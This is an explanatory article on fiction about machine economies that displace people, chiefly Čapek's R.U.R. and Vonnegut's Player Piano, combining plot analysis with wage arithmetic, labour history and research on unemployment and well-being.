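# Fiction about automated economies that exclude or outgrow people

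## What does it mean for an economy to exclude or outgrow people?

Since about 1920, plays, stories and novels have imagined a machine economy, in which machines or software do most of the producing and sometimes the managing, trading and consuming. An early example is Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot". In its last act, the Robots have killed all other humans and tell the last man alive that they have no room left to store the things they have made. When he asks who the things were for, a Robot says they were for the next generation, although the Robots do not know how to make more Robots.

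This economy is healthy if measured by output, but it has no people left to buy the goods, own the factories or form opinions about what the factories should make. Later writers mostly remove people from only one of these roles, so it helps to separate the roles before looking at any story closely.

### Five roles

In a bakery, the worker bakes. The manager schedules shifts, orders flour and dismisses a baker who keeps arriving late. The customer pays for the bread. The owner keeps whatever remains after the bills, and can sell the shop or close it.

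The fifth role is deciding what production is for. It is harder to see than the others because in a market no single person fills it. Customers do some of the deciding when they buy rye loaves instead of white, owners when they invest in one shop and not another, and governments through taxes and law. In a planned economy, a ministry may do nearly all of it.

Most people fill several roles at once. A warehouse worker buys groceries and may own a small part of a few hundred companies through a pension fund. The roles depend on each other, since most people can afford to be customers only because they are workers. So a story may start by removing one role and end with people who have none. But someone who loses a job and holds shares in the machines that replaced it may live very comfortably, and much of the disagreement between the stories is about who holds the shares.

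### Wages, demand and a few other terms

A wage is the price of a worker's time. Suppose hiring a second baker would earn a shop another $200 a day, after paying for the flour. The owner will pay her up to $200 a day. If a machine can do the same work for $60 a day, she can hope for about $60, however skilled she is. If she turns that down, the owner will buy the machine. Economists call the loss of jobs to cheaper machines technological unemployment.

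The baker may have to turn down $60 a day. A subsistence wage is the lowest pay on which a worker can stay alive, and if food, fuel and a room cost her $70 a day, she can't live on $60, however willing she is to accept it. The machine also needs electricity and spare parts, but their cost could fall below the price of a person's dinner.

Demand means wanting something and having the money to pay for it. A hungry person with no money adds nothing to the demand for bread. So when a baker is dismissed, the shoemaker down the street sells one pair fewer. This is a problem for any author who takes away everybody's wages at once, because the factories have no reason to run unless somebody is still buying.

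Businesses can sell to other businesses as well as to consumers. Some of these sales are investment, which is spending now on something that will help to produce more later, as when a bakery buys an oven. Firms in any modern economy sell a great deal to each other, so a shortage of shoppers would not necessarily stop the factories straight away. If all trade were between firms, the economy would be a closed loop in which machines produce for other machines, with no human buyers.

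Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can bake 100 loaves or mend 10 coats, while a person can bake 2 loaves or mend 1 coat. In the time each takes to mend a coat, the machine could bake 10 loaves and the person only 2. If the person mends coats and trades each one for 5 loaves, both sides gain. The machine's owner gives up 5 loaves for a mended coat instead of 10, and the person gets 5 loaves for an hour's work instead of 2. People often cite this principle as a reason to think that humans will always have something to sell. It shows that the person is better off trading than baking alone, but leaves open whether 5 loaves an hour are enough to live on.

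### The main works

The writers differ in which role they take away first. In order of publication, the main works are these:

- *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by Karel Čapek: a factory sells artificial workers so cheap that human labour loses its use.
- *Player Piano* (1952), a novel by Kurt Vonnegut: machines run American industry, and most citizens have their needs met and nothing useful to do.
- *The Midas Plague* (1954), a story by Frederik Pohl: machines turn out so much that every citizen has a burdensome quota of goods to consume.
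- *Autofac* (1955), a story by Philip K. Dick: automatic factories go on supplying the survivors of a war, who would like to run production themselves.
- *Manna* (2003), a short novel by Marshall Brain: software takes over the manager's job in a hamburger restaurant, and then in most other places.
- *Accelerando* (2005), a novel by Charles Stross: artificial and altered minds trade in ways that ordinary people cannot follow.
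- *Daemon* (2006), a novel by Daniel Suarez: a dead programmer's software acquires money, companies and human staff.

The long gap after 1955 is a result of how the works were selected. *Automation*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, lists plenty of fiction from those decades, but many of the machines in these stories are evolving or fighting wars, and few sell anything.

### Exclusion and outgrowing

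Exclusion here means that people lose a role in the economy while the economy itself stays recognisable. The opening of *Manna* is a clear example. What Brain calls the robotic takeover starts at a fast-food restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where a new system replaces middle management and the minimum-wage staff stay on, working harder. The restaurant still sells hamburgers to paying customers. A visitor from 1960 could understand what was on sale and why, and might take some time to notice that no human was giving the orders.

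An economy outgrows people when it becomes too fast, too large or too complex for them to take part in it or understand it. In Stross's *Accelerando*, posthuman minds trade in such a system, called Economics 2.0. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Economics* describes it as something that old-style humanity is not equipped to comprehend and would do best to avoid, since it has its own versions of scams and pyramid schemes. Such a market excludes human traders even if no law bars them. Stock exchanges are already a mild example, because computers there trade within a fraction of a millisecond. A person can own the shares but could never make those trades by hand.

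The difference matters most when considering what could be done. Exclusion has remedies, at least in theory. A law could require restaurants to employ human managers, a tax on the machines could fund payments to the unemployed, and a government could hand out shares. None of these would let a person bargain in an economy that has outgrown people, where no person can read the contracts. People might still receive an allowance from such an economy and be kept fed as customers, for as long as whoever controls it keeps paying.

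The line between excluding people and outgrowing them is not sharp, and a single story can cross it, but neither condition has to lead to the other. The idle citizens of *Player Piano* have lost their place in a system that its engineers understand well. The opposite case, in which people get everything they ask for from a system that nobody understands, predates all seven works.

### Two forerunners: *Erewhon* and *The Machine Stops*

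Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) follows a traveller in an isolated country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machinery. It grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler published in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. The traveller reads the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their machines. It argues that machines evolve as animals do, only far faster, and that they evolve through people. A steam engine cannot reproduce by itself, but neither can red clover, which needs bumblebees to pollinate it. People do the same for engines by building each new one on the pattern of the last, keeping the profitable designs and scrapping the rest. Anyone who does not keep up loses out to neighbours who do. More and more people therefore spend their lives stoking, repairing and improving engines, until it is hard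 to tell whether the machines serve people or people serve the machines.

In this argument, people have, if anything, too much work, but they lose the fifth role, the say over what the work is for. The treatise is less convincing on how that happens. As long as owners choose the engine that weaves cloth most cheaply, the people who want cloth still decide what the work is for, and the stoker works for them, not for the engine. Butler also presents the opposing view through a second Erewhonian writer, who holds that machines are only extra limbs. The *Automation* entry nevertheless credits *Erewhon* with being the first to consider a mechanical system that sustains itself and evolves independently. According to H. Bruce Franklin, in *Computers in Fiction*, the fear that machines would evolve until they replaced people soon became commonplace.

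The English novelist E. M. Forster wrote *The Machine Stops* (1909) in answer to the optimistic futures of H. G. Wells. In the story, people live alone in identical underground rooms, where they press buttons for food, clothing, music, a bath or a bed. They lecture to each other over a kind of video telephone. Forster mentions no wages or prices. Some people still have duties on the system, which everyone calls the Machine, but people are chiefly its customers, and for a long time it supplies them well.

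In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine's designers are dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. No one "understood the monster as a whole". Forster shows the small consequences of this well. Air-ships fly empty on a perfect timetable because continuing the service is easier than stopping it. Every bed on earth is the same size, and Vashti, who would like a smaller one, knows that a second size would require vast alterations. The Central Committee only announces changes that it did not cause. Production continues, but it has become less connected to what anyone wants.

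Then things begin to break. The music develops a gasping noise, and Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water, but they protest when they lose their beds, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. No one alive knows how to repair it. Light and air fail, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels outside their rooms.

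Vashti's rebellious son Kuno offers an explanation long before this. He tells her that the Machine proceeds, "but not to our goal", and that it would let people die if it could work without them. Very little else in the story suggests that the Machine has a goal of its own. It runs on old instructions that nobody can revise, which is enough to kill people who have forgotten how to live without it, and it does not outlast them. Kuno still believes that outcasts called the Homeless survive on the surface of the earth, where they have had to live without the Machine.

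## How does cheap robot labour make people superfluous in R.U.R.?

Forster's story has no wages or prices, but *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) has both in its opening scene. In this English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Harry Domin manages the world's only Robot factory, on a remote island. The play opens with him dictating letters to customers, including a New York agency that has ordered 5,000 Robots and a Hamburg firm that has ordered 15,000. The Robots are living beings that the factory kneads from a paste, a thousand to a trough, with nerves and veins made in a spinning mill.

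### The cheapest worker

Domin asks a visitor, Helena Glory, what sort of worker is best in practical terms. She suggests an honest and hard-working one, but he tells her that the best worker is the cheapest, and the cheapest is the one who needs least. Young Rossum, the engineer who designed the Robot, studied the human body and removed whatever did not help with the work. A man likes to feel happy, play the piano and go for walks, none of which helps him weave or count. Fabry, the technical manager, says that childhood is a waste too.

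Wages have to cover workers' food, rent and children, and most of this spending is no use to the factory, so an employer can save money by buying Robots, which cost very little beyond the work they do. The managers also judge every change to the Robots by whether it saves money. Dr Gall, the head of research, is adding nerves for pain because a Robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine and break a finger. When Helena asks for a soul as well, Busman, the business manager, objects that it would raise the cost of production.

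Busman says a Robot costs $150 fully dressed, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It costs three quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food, and Fabry says it replaces two and a half workmen. Half a million Robots grow corn in Argentina. The company weaves its own cloth and exports it at a fifth of what other factories charge. Prices in general have fallen to a third of their old level, and a pound of bread in Europe costs two cents.

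Once one firm buys Robots, its competitors have to follow, and Busman expects that factories that hesitate will "go pop like chestnuts". Suppose two cotton mills sell the same cloth at the same price, and one of them buys Robots. It can then sell the cloth for less than the other mill pays its weavers to make it. The owner of the second mill may be fond of his weavers, but he must buy Robots too or close, and the weavers lose their jobs either way.

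### A man's wage in bread

A dismissed weaver might offer to work for less. But his old employer can get an hour of Robot labour for 0.75 cents, and a Robot does the work of two and a half men. An hour of the weaver's work is therefore worth 0.75 ÷ 2.5 = 0.3 cents to the employer. With bread at two cents a pound, that would buy him about two and a half ounces.

At the wage that would keep him in his job, a worker earns three cents in a ten-hour day, which buys a pound and a half of bread. That is roughly 1,800 calories, too few for a man doing heavy work, and he has nothing left for rent, fuel or a family.

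Busman predicts that in five years everything will cost a tenth of what it does now. Whether this helps the weaver depends on whether "everything" includes the weaver's wages.

| | Robot, per hour | One man's matching wage, per hour | Bread, per lb | Bread for an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busman's figures | 0.75 cents | 0.3 cents | 2 cents | 0.15 lb |
| Only bread falls to a tenth | 0.75 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.2 cents | 1.5 lb |
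| Bread and Robots both fall to a tenth | 0.075 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.15 lb |

If only bread gets cheaper, the weaver can earn fifteen pounds of it a day and is no longer hungry, but if Robots get cheaper at the same rate, he is back where he started. The last row looks closer to what Busman has in mind. The best Robots last about twenty years, so at twelve hours a day the purchase price of $150 comes to about 0.17 cents an hour. Most of a Robot's hourly cost of 0.75 cents must then be food and upkeep, which get cheaper along with everything else, so cheaper bread also lowers the cost of the Robots that compete with the weaver.

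The calculation assumes that Robots can do any job and that the factory can make enough of them. In Čapek's one comic exception, the island's managers cook their own lunch because Robots have no sense of taste. The figures show why falling prices alone do not protect a worker whose wage is also falling, but whether machines would push wages this low in reality depends on much more than this calculation.

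### Domin's promise

Alquist, who is in charge of building, says that all the workers in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, and says that in ten years Robots will produce so much corn and cloth that things will have practically no price. Poverty will end, he says, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist answers that this sounds too much like Paradise, and that there was some kind of virtue in toil and weariness.

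Neither of them asks how a person without a wage gets the bread. Bread that is "practically without price" still has a price. In David Wyllie's modern translation of Čapek, Domin goes further and says that everyone will be able to take as much as he needs. That would solve the problem, but some owner or government would have to give the bread away. Domin himself sells Robots for money, and he accepts coal as part payment from the New York agency.

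Alquist's case for work is a moral one. He lays bricks himself although he has Robots to do it, and he prays for mankind to return to its labours. This view of manual work is easier for a company director like him to hold. In the third act, Domin defends himself by describing the dreadful, humiliating labour that people did for a crust of bread, and says he wanted to turn all mankind into an aristocracy served by mechanical slaves. A street-sweeper might well prefer that to Alquist's virtue. Alquist is more convincing when he says that the company's shareholders dreamed of dividends and never of freeing anyone.

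The second act takes place ten years after the first, when the abundance should have arrived. Helena, now married to Domin, recalls the years between. Workmen in America revolted and smashed the Robots. People gave the Robots firearms to fight the workmen, and governments then used Robots as soldiers in many wars. Domin calls these events passing troubles. An old newspaper reports that Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory and that Robot infantry has fired on a crowd in Madrid.

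So unemployment does its damage indirectly, by causing a rebellion that gives people a reason to arm the Robots. The unemployed have also lost a protection they may not have known they had. An employer who needs no workers need not fear a strike, and a government with an army of Robots does not need its citizens to fight for it.

Hunger never appears on stage, although the bread calculation implies it. Gall says that people would stone anyone who demanded an end to Robot production, because it is more convenient to let Robots do the work. In Wyllie's translation, Alquist complains of a world where people stuff themselves without even standing up. Čapek does not explain who feeds them or what they pay with. Nobody needs the work of the people in the second act, but they still seem to eat, so they are superfluous in a milder sense than Busman's figures suggest.

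### Why nobody stops the factory

Helena asks Gall whether anyone has tried to stop it. He tells her that the universities have sent long petitions asking for fewer Robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers everywhere are "ordering Robots like mad". A manufacturer who stopped buying first would lose to his rivals, and a government that did so would have a smaller army than its neighbours.

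When the revolt has reached the house, Busman turns this into a general rule, saying that demand, not managers, controls output. Wyllie's translation has a longer version of the speech, in which every greedy little order adds a pebble to an avalanche while the managers chat about technology and progress.

He excuses himself too easily. Competition forces the customers to buy Robots, but nothing forces the company to sell them, because it has no competitor. One factory makes all the Robots, from a secret recipe that Domin keeps in a safe. The company could have made fewer and charged more. Helena shows how easily production could have been stopped when she burns both copies of the recipe in her fireplace one morning. She is too late, since the Robots have already formed an organisation at Le Havre, and she has unknowingly burnt the one thing the managers could have bargained with. Domin, meanwhile,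 has responded to the first news of revolt by planning a factory in every country, to make "National Robots" of different colours and languages who will hate each other and so never unite.

The characters also argue about what caused the revolt. Gall confesses that he altered some of the Robots to make them more human, and Helena admits that she asked him to. Busman works out that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in a million, and blames the total number of Robots instead. He thinks a revolt was bound to happen once Robots were stronger than people. But Gall's changes could still have caused it, because a few hundred leaders may be enough, and one of the altered Robots is Radius, who leads the attack on the house.

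Radius complains to Helena that Robots can do everything, while people only give orders and talk. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, connects this with Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on what the slave makes. Radius has noticed this dependence, and with the human workers already gone, he sees no reason to keep the managers. The Robots' manifesto orders them to kill all mankind but preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work. They spare Alquist because he works with his hands.

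### The end of births

Before the attack, Helena reads in the newspaper that another week has passed without a recorded birth. She asks Gall why, and he says that nobody knows. He adds that people are becoming superfluous, and that one might almost think Nature had taken offence at the Robots. Her servant Nana believes it is a punishment. In Wyllie's translation, Alquist says women have stopped having children because the world has become a paradise where nobody has to work or suffer any more and there is no need for men.

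None of this explains why births stop. People who lose their work may put off having children because they cannot afford them or have lost heart, and births would then fall. But it is hard to see why they would stop entirely, all over the world, among shareholders as well as dismissed weavers. Cheap labour leads naturally to unemployment and, with some help from governments, to Robot armies, but it does not lead to the end of births. Čapek asserts that births end because he needs an image of a species that no longer has any use.

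Victor Olander of the Illinois State Federation of Labor drew a related economic argument from the play in speeches to union conventions in the late 1920s. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012), a history of how the play's first audiences understood it, describes how he compared the quickly made Robot with an American worker. To produce the worker, two migrants had to cross the Atlantic, find jobs and each other, marry, set up a home and have a child, who would be of no use to an employer until after years of school and an apprenticeship. Employers who paid bare survival wages were avoiding that cost. By this reasoning, a wage can be high enough to keep a worker alive but too low to raise the next one, and the weaver's 0.3 cents an hour would be too low for either.

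### What would a Robot buy?

Helena also wants the Robots to be paid. Hallemeier, who trains them, is amused and asks what they would do with the money, since they will eat pineapples or straw and enjoy nothing. He does not notice that this might be a problem for the company's customers. Each Robot they put to work replaces two and a half workers who used to buy goods such as cloth, and the Robot buys nothing. Later writers made this problem a subject in its own right, but the play treats it as a joke.

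While the Robots surround the house, Busman, who has been balancing the company's books, proposes to sell them the recipe for their own manufacture in exchange for safe passage. The offer makes business sense because Robots wear out within about twenty years and cannot reproduce, so they need the recipe. Then Helena confesses that she has burnt it, and Busman remembers that the safe also holds half a billion in banknotes and cheques. He runs out with the money, certain that it will buy anything. He shows it to the Robots, touches the fence that his colleagues have electrified, and dies.

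The Robots never reply to his offer, but Hallemeier had explained ten years earlier why such an offer would be hopeless. Money is useful to someone who wants goods and has to get them from other people. The Robots outside want hardly anything, and they have already taken the factories.

Selver's 1923 translation is a poor guide to what happens after the massacre. Kinyon points out that it cuts a second Robot leader, Damon, and gives some of his lines to Radius. Wyllie's translation keeps Damon. A committee of Robots tells Alquist, the last man alive, about their full warehouses. The Robots have even lengthened their working hours.

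The Robots explain that the goods are for the next generation, which would be an ordinary investment if they could expect their population to grow. When they win, Radius announces that new Robots will need many houses and orders Alquist to build them. But the machines that should produce the new Robots turn out only lumps of bloody flesh, and the committee knows this. The Robots keep working anyway. Their manifesto requires work to continue and includes no conditions for stopping.

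The Robots do at last want something, the secret of life, and they try to buy it. Damon offers Alquist any price, but Alquist is a builder and doesn't know the secret. Damon then demands that he experiment on living Robots, and Alquist picks Damon. During the experiment Damon orders him to keep cutting, but afterwards Damon staggers out crying that it is better to be alive. Kinyon reads this as a conflict between obedience to duty and a new desire to live.

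Young Rossum made the Robots cheap by leaving out everything they might want for themselves, and in the first act Domin tells Helena that they have no interest in life. By the end they fear death, and two of them, Primus and a Robot also named Helena, are in love. In Domin's terms, these feelings bring back an expense that Rossum had removed. Alquist sends the couple out into the world as a new Adam and Eve, and Čapek does not say what becomes of the goods that fill the warehouses.

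### From rebel to machine

The play opened in Prague in January 1921 and in New York in October 1922, where it ran for more than 180 performances. At the time, industrial workers were striking in record numbers, and Russia had been through a revolution and a civil war. According to Higbie, reviewers took the Robots' revolt as a comment on real workers, and their sympathies were divided.

Mainstream reviewers sided with the human characters. John Corbin of the *New York Times* thought the true enemy of civilisation was the mechanised human being, with stunted intelligence and sympathies. Robert Allerton Parker, in *The Independent*, thought the Robots symbolised a proletariat whose numbers might overwhelm the finer things in life. A reader in Brooklyn blamed the philanthropists, who built libraries for workers who were told at the factory not to think.

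Labour writers usually sided with the Robots, at least partly. The journal of the Electrical Workers' union approved of them for rebelling, forming a union and taking over the world. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, assumed the "people" the Robots kill were the ruling class. She thought employers would be delighted to have a formula for standardised workers. *Labor Age* recommended the play as a warning to capitalism, but found it weak on how workers should rule after winning.

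This evidence comes mostly from critics, editors and people who wrote to newspapers, so it may not show what the rest of the audience thought. Still, the early reviewers in Higbie wrote a lot about the revolt and strikingly little about the unemployment that Busman and Alquist take for granted in the first act.

By the early 1930s, Higbie finds, people imagined the robot as a machine, and it had lost much of its connection with workers who rebel. Unions and radicals often used it to stand for technological unemployment. The Robots of the 1922 production wore plain uniforms and looked much like people, but those of the 1929 New York production had riveted helmets. In January 1929 a British showman arrived in New York with a metal automaton called Eric Robot, which had the letters R.U.R. across its chest. Factories were automating, and then the Depression brought mass unemployment. In 1931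 the American Federation of Musicians ran advertisements that rebuked "the Robot" for bringing recorded music into cinemas.

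## Why are people provided for but unwanted in Player Piano?

In *Player Piano*, Vonnegut (1952) has the government tax the machines to feed people without work, whereas Čapek never explains who feeds them in *R.U.R.* The novel takes place in the United States about ten years after a war in which managers and engineers learned to run the factories while everyone else was away fighting. The soldiers came home to factories that could run without them. They rioted, and the government jailed thousands. In Ilium, New York, the engineers now live on one side of a river and almost everyone else lives on the other, in Homestead. Nobody in Homestead starves, but few people there do work that anyone needs.

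### A machinist on tape

Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works, inspects fifty lathes that cut shafts for small electric motors. Years earlier, as a new graduate, he helped make the tape that runs them. He and two other engineers asked a foreman for his best machinist, and the foreman pointed out Rudy Hertz. They connected a recorder to the controls of Rudy's lathe and had him make a shaft. The tape recorded when he turned on the power, what speed he set and how he moved the cutting tool. A copy now runs as a loop in a steel box, and its signals drive as many lathes as Paul switches on.

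The engineers thanked Rudy by buying him a beer. An employer normally has to pay for a machinist's skill by the hour, because the skill stays with the machinist. Once the company has the tape, it can make a thousand shafts without paying Rudy or any other machinist.

The tape can't adapt the way Rudy could. The lathes are wearing out and spoiling shafts, and a machinist might have noticed the wear and corrected for it. Paul still reckons they waste only a tenth as much as they did under human control. He remembers that rejects used to start climbing around 5 December, because workers were thinking about Christmas.

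### Sorting the useful from the useless

EPICAC XIV, a computer that fills 31 chambers of Carlsbad Caverns, decides how many refrigerators, door knobs and packs of cards the country will have and what they will cost. It also decides how many engineers and managers the economy needs, what test scores separate useful people from useless ones, and how many of the rest the country can support.

Lasher, a chaplain in Homestead, tells Paul that his son was one of 600 young people competing for 27 college places. Lasher has made up the son to see how Paul will react, but Paul finds nothing odd in the numbers. Nobody gets a permanent job at the Works without a graduate degree. People who have no other income and can't do any job better than a machine must choose between 25 years in the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. In the Army, they drill with wooden rifles. Members of the Corps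 call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks", and about forty of them stand around on a bridge while one man fills a hole two feet wide.

Paul suggests that the boy might open a repair shop. Lasher answers that every laid-off man had the same idea, and that Ilium would end up with one repairman for every broken article. The remaining trades can't employ everyone whom machines have replaced.

There might be more of those trades than Lasher allows. Paul and his friends once designed a fully mechanised saloon, with conveyor belts to serve the drinks and seats shaped by an anthropologist. Customers queued for blocks on its first day, but within a week five customers counted as busy. A badly lit Victorian bar with a human bartender opened almost next door and prospered. The engineers' country club has voted against machine waiters. People in this novel like to be served by other people, and such work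 could employ a good part of Homestead if its residents had more money to spend as they chose.

### Who owns the plants and who pays for the goods?

The Shah of Bratpuhr, a foreign spiritual leader on an official tour, sees the road crews and asks who owns these slaves. His guide, Halyard of the State Department, says they are citizens whom the government employs. Asked where the money comes from, Halyard says it comes from taxes on machines and personal incomes, and that the Army and the Corps spend their pay on more products. When the Shah calls this communism, Halyard objects that industry is privately owned and managed. A committee of business leaders coordinates it to avoid what he calls the waste of competition. Morse, in *Sensational Implications*, calls the arrangement private socialism.

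Halyard says the government taxes "that part of industry's income that once went into labor". Taken literally, this would stop automation. Suppose a machinist costs a company $100 a week, and a tape-driven lathe does the same work for $40. If the government takes the whole $100, the company is $40 worse off than when it employed the machinist, so it would do better to keep him. A tax of up to $60, the amount the lathe saves, leaves the company no worse off, but then the machinist receives at most $60. He can receive his old income only if the automated plant produces more or wastes less than he did. Halyard says it does both, so the scheme can work.

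Factory owners in *Player Piano* can still collect a profit, but they have lost most of the other powers that usually come with ownership. Output and prices are set by EPICAC XIV, a government computer worth nine billion dollars according to the officer guarding it. The plant doesn't control hiring either, since the personnel machines allow Ilium one lubrication engineer and will reject a second. Moore (2019), in *The Price of Mechanization*, argues that the novel is less about robots taking jobs than about how automation hides a consolidation of power. The separation of ownership from control in Ilium supports this reading, although placing that power in a single computer in a cave makes it much easier to see than it would be in real life.

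The customer has lost most of his choices as well. Edgar Hagstrohm of the Corps, whom the personnel machines select for the Shah as the average American, lives in a steel house with his wife Wanda and two children. Deductions from his pay cover the house, furniture, car and insurance, and when he finishes paying for an appliance, the payroll machines replace it with a newer model. Edgar keeps thirty dollars to spend as he likes, so this stops short of the compulsory consumption that Frederik Pohl imagined two years later. Halyard admires the system because it makes demand predictable. He recalls a boyhood neighbour who spent all his money on an electric organ while still cooking on kerosene, but Edgar envies the man.

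### General Electric and Norbert Wiener

Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 to 1950, as Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019) recounts. The company was developing record-playback, a system that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. According to Portside's *Kurt Vonnegut Warned Us About the Dangers of Automation*, someone privately showed him a prototype that milled rotor blades for gas turbines, and he was under orders not to publicise it in case it alarmed the union. Some managers and engineers told him in private that they worried about losing the workers' craftsmanship, but none of them objected in public.

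In an interview that Morse quotes, Vonnegut remembered a milling machine that ran on punch cards, which sounds less like a recording of a man's hands than the novel's record-playback machine does. Whichever machine he saw, the one in the novel works like the player piano in the Homestead saloon, which repeats a performance from a roll of punched paper. Rudy, who doesn't realise what his own recording did, puts a nickel in the piano and says you can almost see a ghost at the keys.

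Paul, who credits his ideas about automation to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, says the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener warned that a person of mediocre attainments or less would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He pointed out that no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The weaver in *R.U.R.* has the same problem. Morse cites the scholar David Hughes, who thinks Vonnegut drew mainly on Wiener's popular book of 1950, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In it, Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the 1930s look like a pleasant joke.

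Vonnegut accepts Wiener's premise but removes the poverty. His displaced workers have houses, medical insurance and pensions, so their remaining troubles must have a cause other than poverty.

### What industry did instead

Most of American industry adopted numerical control instead of record-playback, as the historian David Noble describes in *Forces of Production* (1984). In this method, a programmer calculates the cutting tool's path from a drawing and puts it on punched tape as a list of numbers, so no machinist has to make the part first. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funded by the US Air Force, demonstrated such a machine in 1952, the year the novel came out.

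The Air Force had a good technical reason to prefer numerical control. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that even an excellent machinist would struggle to cut by hand, and a recorder can only copy what somebody has done. Noble argues that this doesn't explain why managers also preferred numerical control for ordinary work. With record-playback, the machinist makes the program, so a company that wants a new part has to go back to him. Numerical control moved programming to office staff who answered to management and usually did not belong to the machinists' union. The machinist was then supposed to only load metal and watch, but Noble found that many shops still needed skilled operators to catch mistakes in the tapes and allow for worn tools.

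So the technology that makes Rudy superfluous in the novel is the one Noble thinks would have left machinists with more control. Both accounts can be right, because the effect depends on how often the product changes. Ilium has been cutting the same shaft for more than a decade, so one recording of Rudy's work was enough. A workshop that made something different every week would have needed him to make a new recording each time, and he could have bargained for more than a beer.

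### What are people for?

Paul's wife Anita defends the system when he worries about Lasher's son. She asks whether the boy is starving, and says he has a home, warm clothes and everything else he would have if he were "running a stupid machine", swearing at it and fighting with the foreman. Paul tells her that she is right and that people only need time to get used to the change.

Lasher gives the answer that Paul couldn't find. For generations, he says, Americans learned to value competition, productivity and usefulness, and then the engineers took away their part in it. Paul asks why people complained so much about their jobs when they had them. Lasher answers that the sense of taking part had been fading since before the last war, because many workers did not understand the machines they ran or the things they made. This is probably true, but it weakens his case, because people lost less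 to the machines if their old jobs were already so unsatisfying.

Vonnegut does better when he shows people getting something useful to do. When Paul's car breaks down on a hill, a man from a Corps crew takes five minutes to cut a new fuel pump gasket from the sweatband of his hat. Paul offers him two five-dollar bills, and the man accepts one, the first money he has earned in five years. Then he writes down his name in case Paul knows of a job.

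The Shah's party visits the Hagstrohms' kitchen, where an official boasts that the appliances can cook, wash and dry in seconds. The interpreter keeps asking what Wanda Hagstrohm does then. "Live!" says the official. When they ask Wanda, she mentions television and the children. Her ultrasonic washer has been broken for a month, and she likes doing the laundry in a tub because it gives her something to do. Morse notes that near the end of the book, the Shah wants to ask the computer what people are for.

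Engineers are not safe either. Bud Calhoun, who manages Ilium's petroleum terminal, invents a device that runs the terminal better than he does. The company gives him a $500 award and abolishes his job, along with those of 71 other people who do the same work. He would like to be a designer, but the personnel machines rely on his test results, which show no aptitude for design. When he comes to ask Paul for a job, he learns that Paul's secretary, Katharine Finch, spends much of her day deciding which visitors may enter the plant. He describes a box with buttons and lights that could do this for under a hundred dollars, and she bursts into tears. Bud means no harm and gains nothing from the idea; he just enjoys inventing. Nobody in the system is responsible for asking whether an invention is worth what it replaces.

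All this is strong evidence that Homestead is unhappy, but weaker evidence that uselessness is the reason. Its residents also live with public records of their IQs, a president who only reads out speeches, and managers who joke that they never did work. Electric Literature compares the Corps to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, and argues that both would keep people alive without giving them anything to live for. But the Corps gives its members orders and fills their days with obviously unnecessary work, while someone with a basic income could spend the day fixing neighbours' cars.

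### Is an income enough?

Paul's friend Finnerty claims that alcoholism, suicide and divorce have risen along with the number of vacuum tubes. Paul replies that Finnerty can't prove a connection. A later review, *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, 2009), pooled 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16 per cent of people with jobs. The harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, so lack of money probably causes part of it.

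An experiment has to hold income constant to separate the effect of work from the effect of money. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount in weekly cash, and compared both with a control group. Work improved well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to go on working for nothing. This is the best evidence for Lasher, although people in a refugee camp have unusually few other ways to fill a day. It also partly supports the idea behind the Corps, because the researchers created the jobs for the experiment.

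People may not need much work to get the benefit. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed more than 70,000 British adults for *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019) and found that the risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent when people without paid work took a job of eight hours a week or less. Longer hours brought no further gain. Healthier people may find jobs more easily, so the job may not have caused all of that fall.

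Other studies suggest that much of the harm of unemployment comes from the shame of not working. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no job. Nobody expects a pensioner to work. Rudy Hertz, who was about to retire when the engineers recorded him, is also the most contented man in the Homestead saloon. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more people around them were also out of work. Paul's hope that people will get used to the change may be more reasonable than the novel makes it sound.

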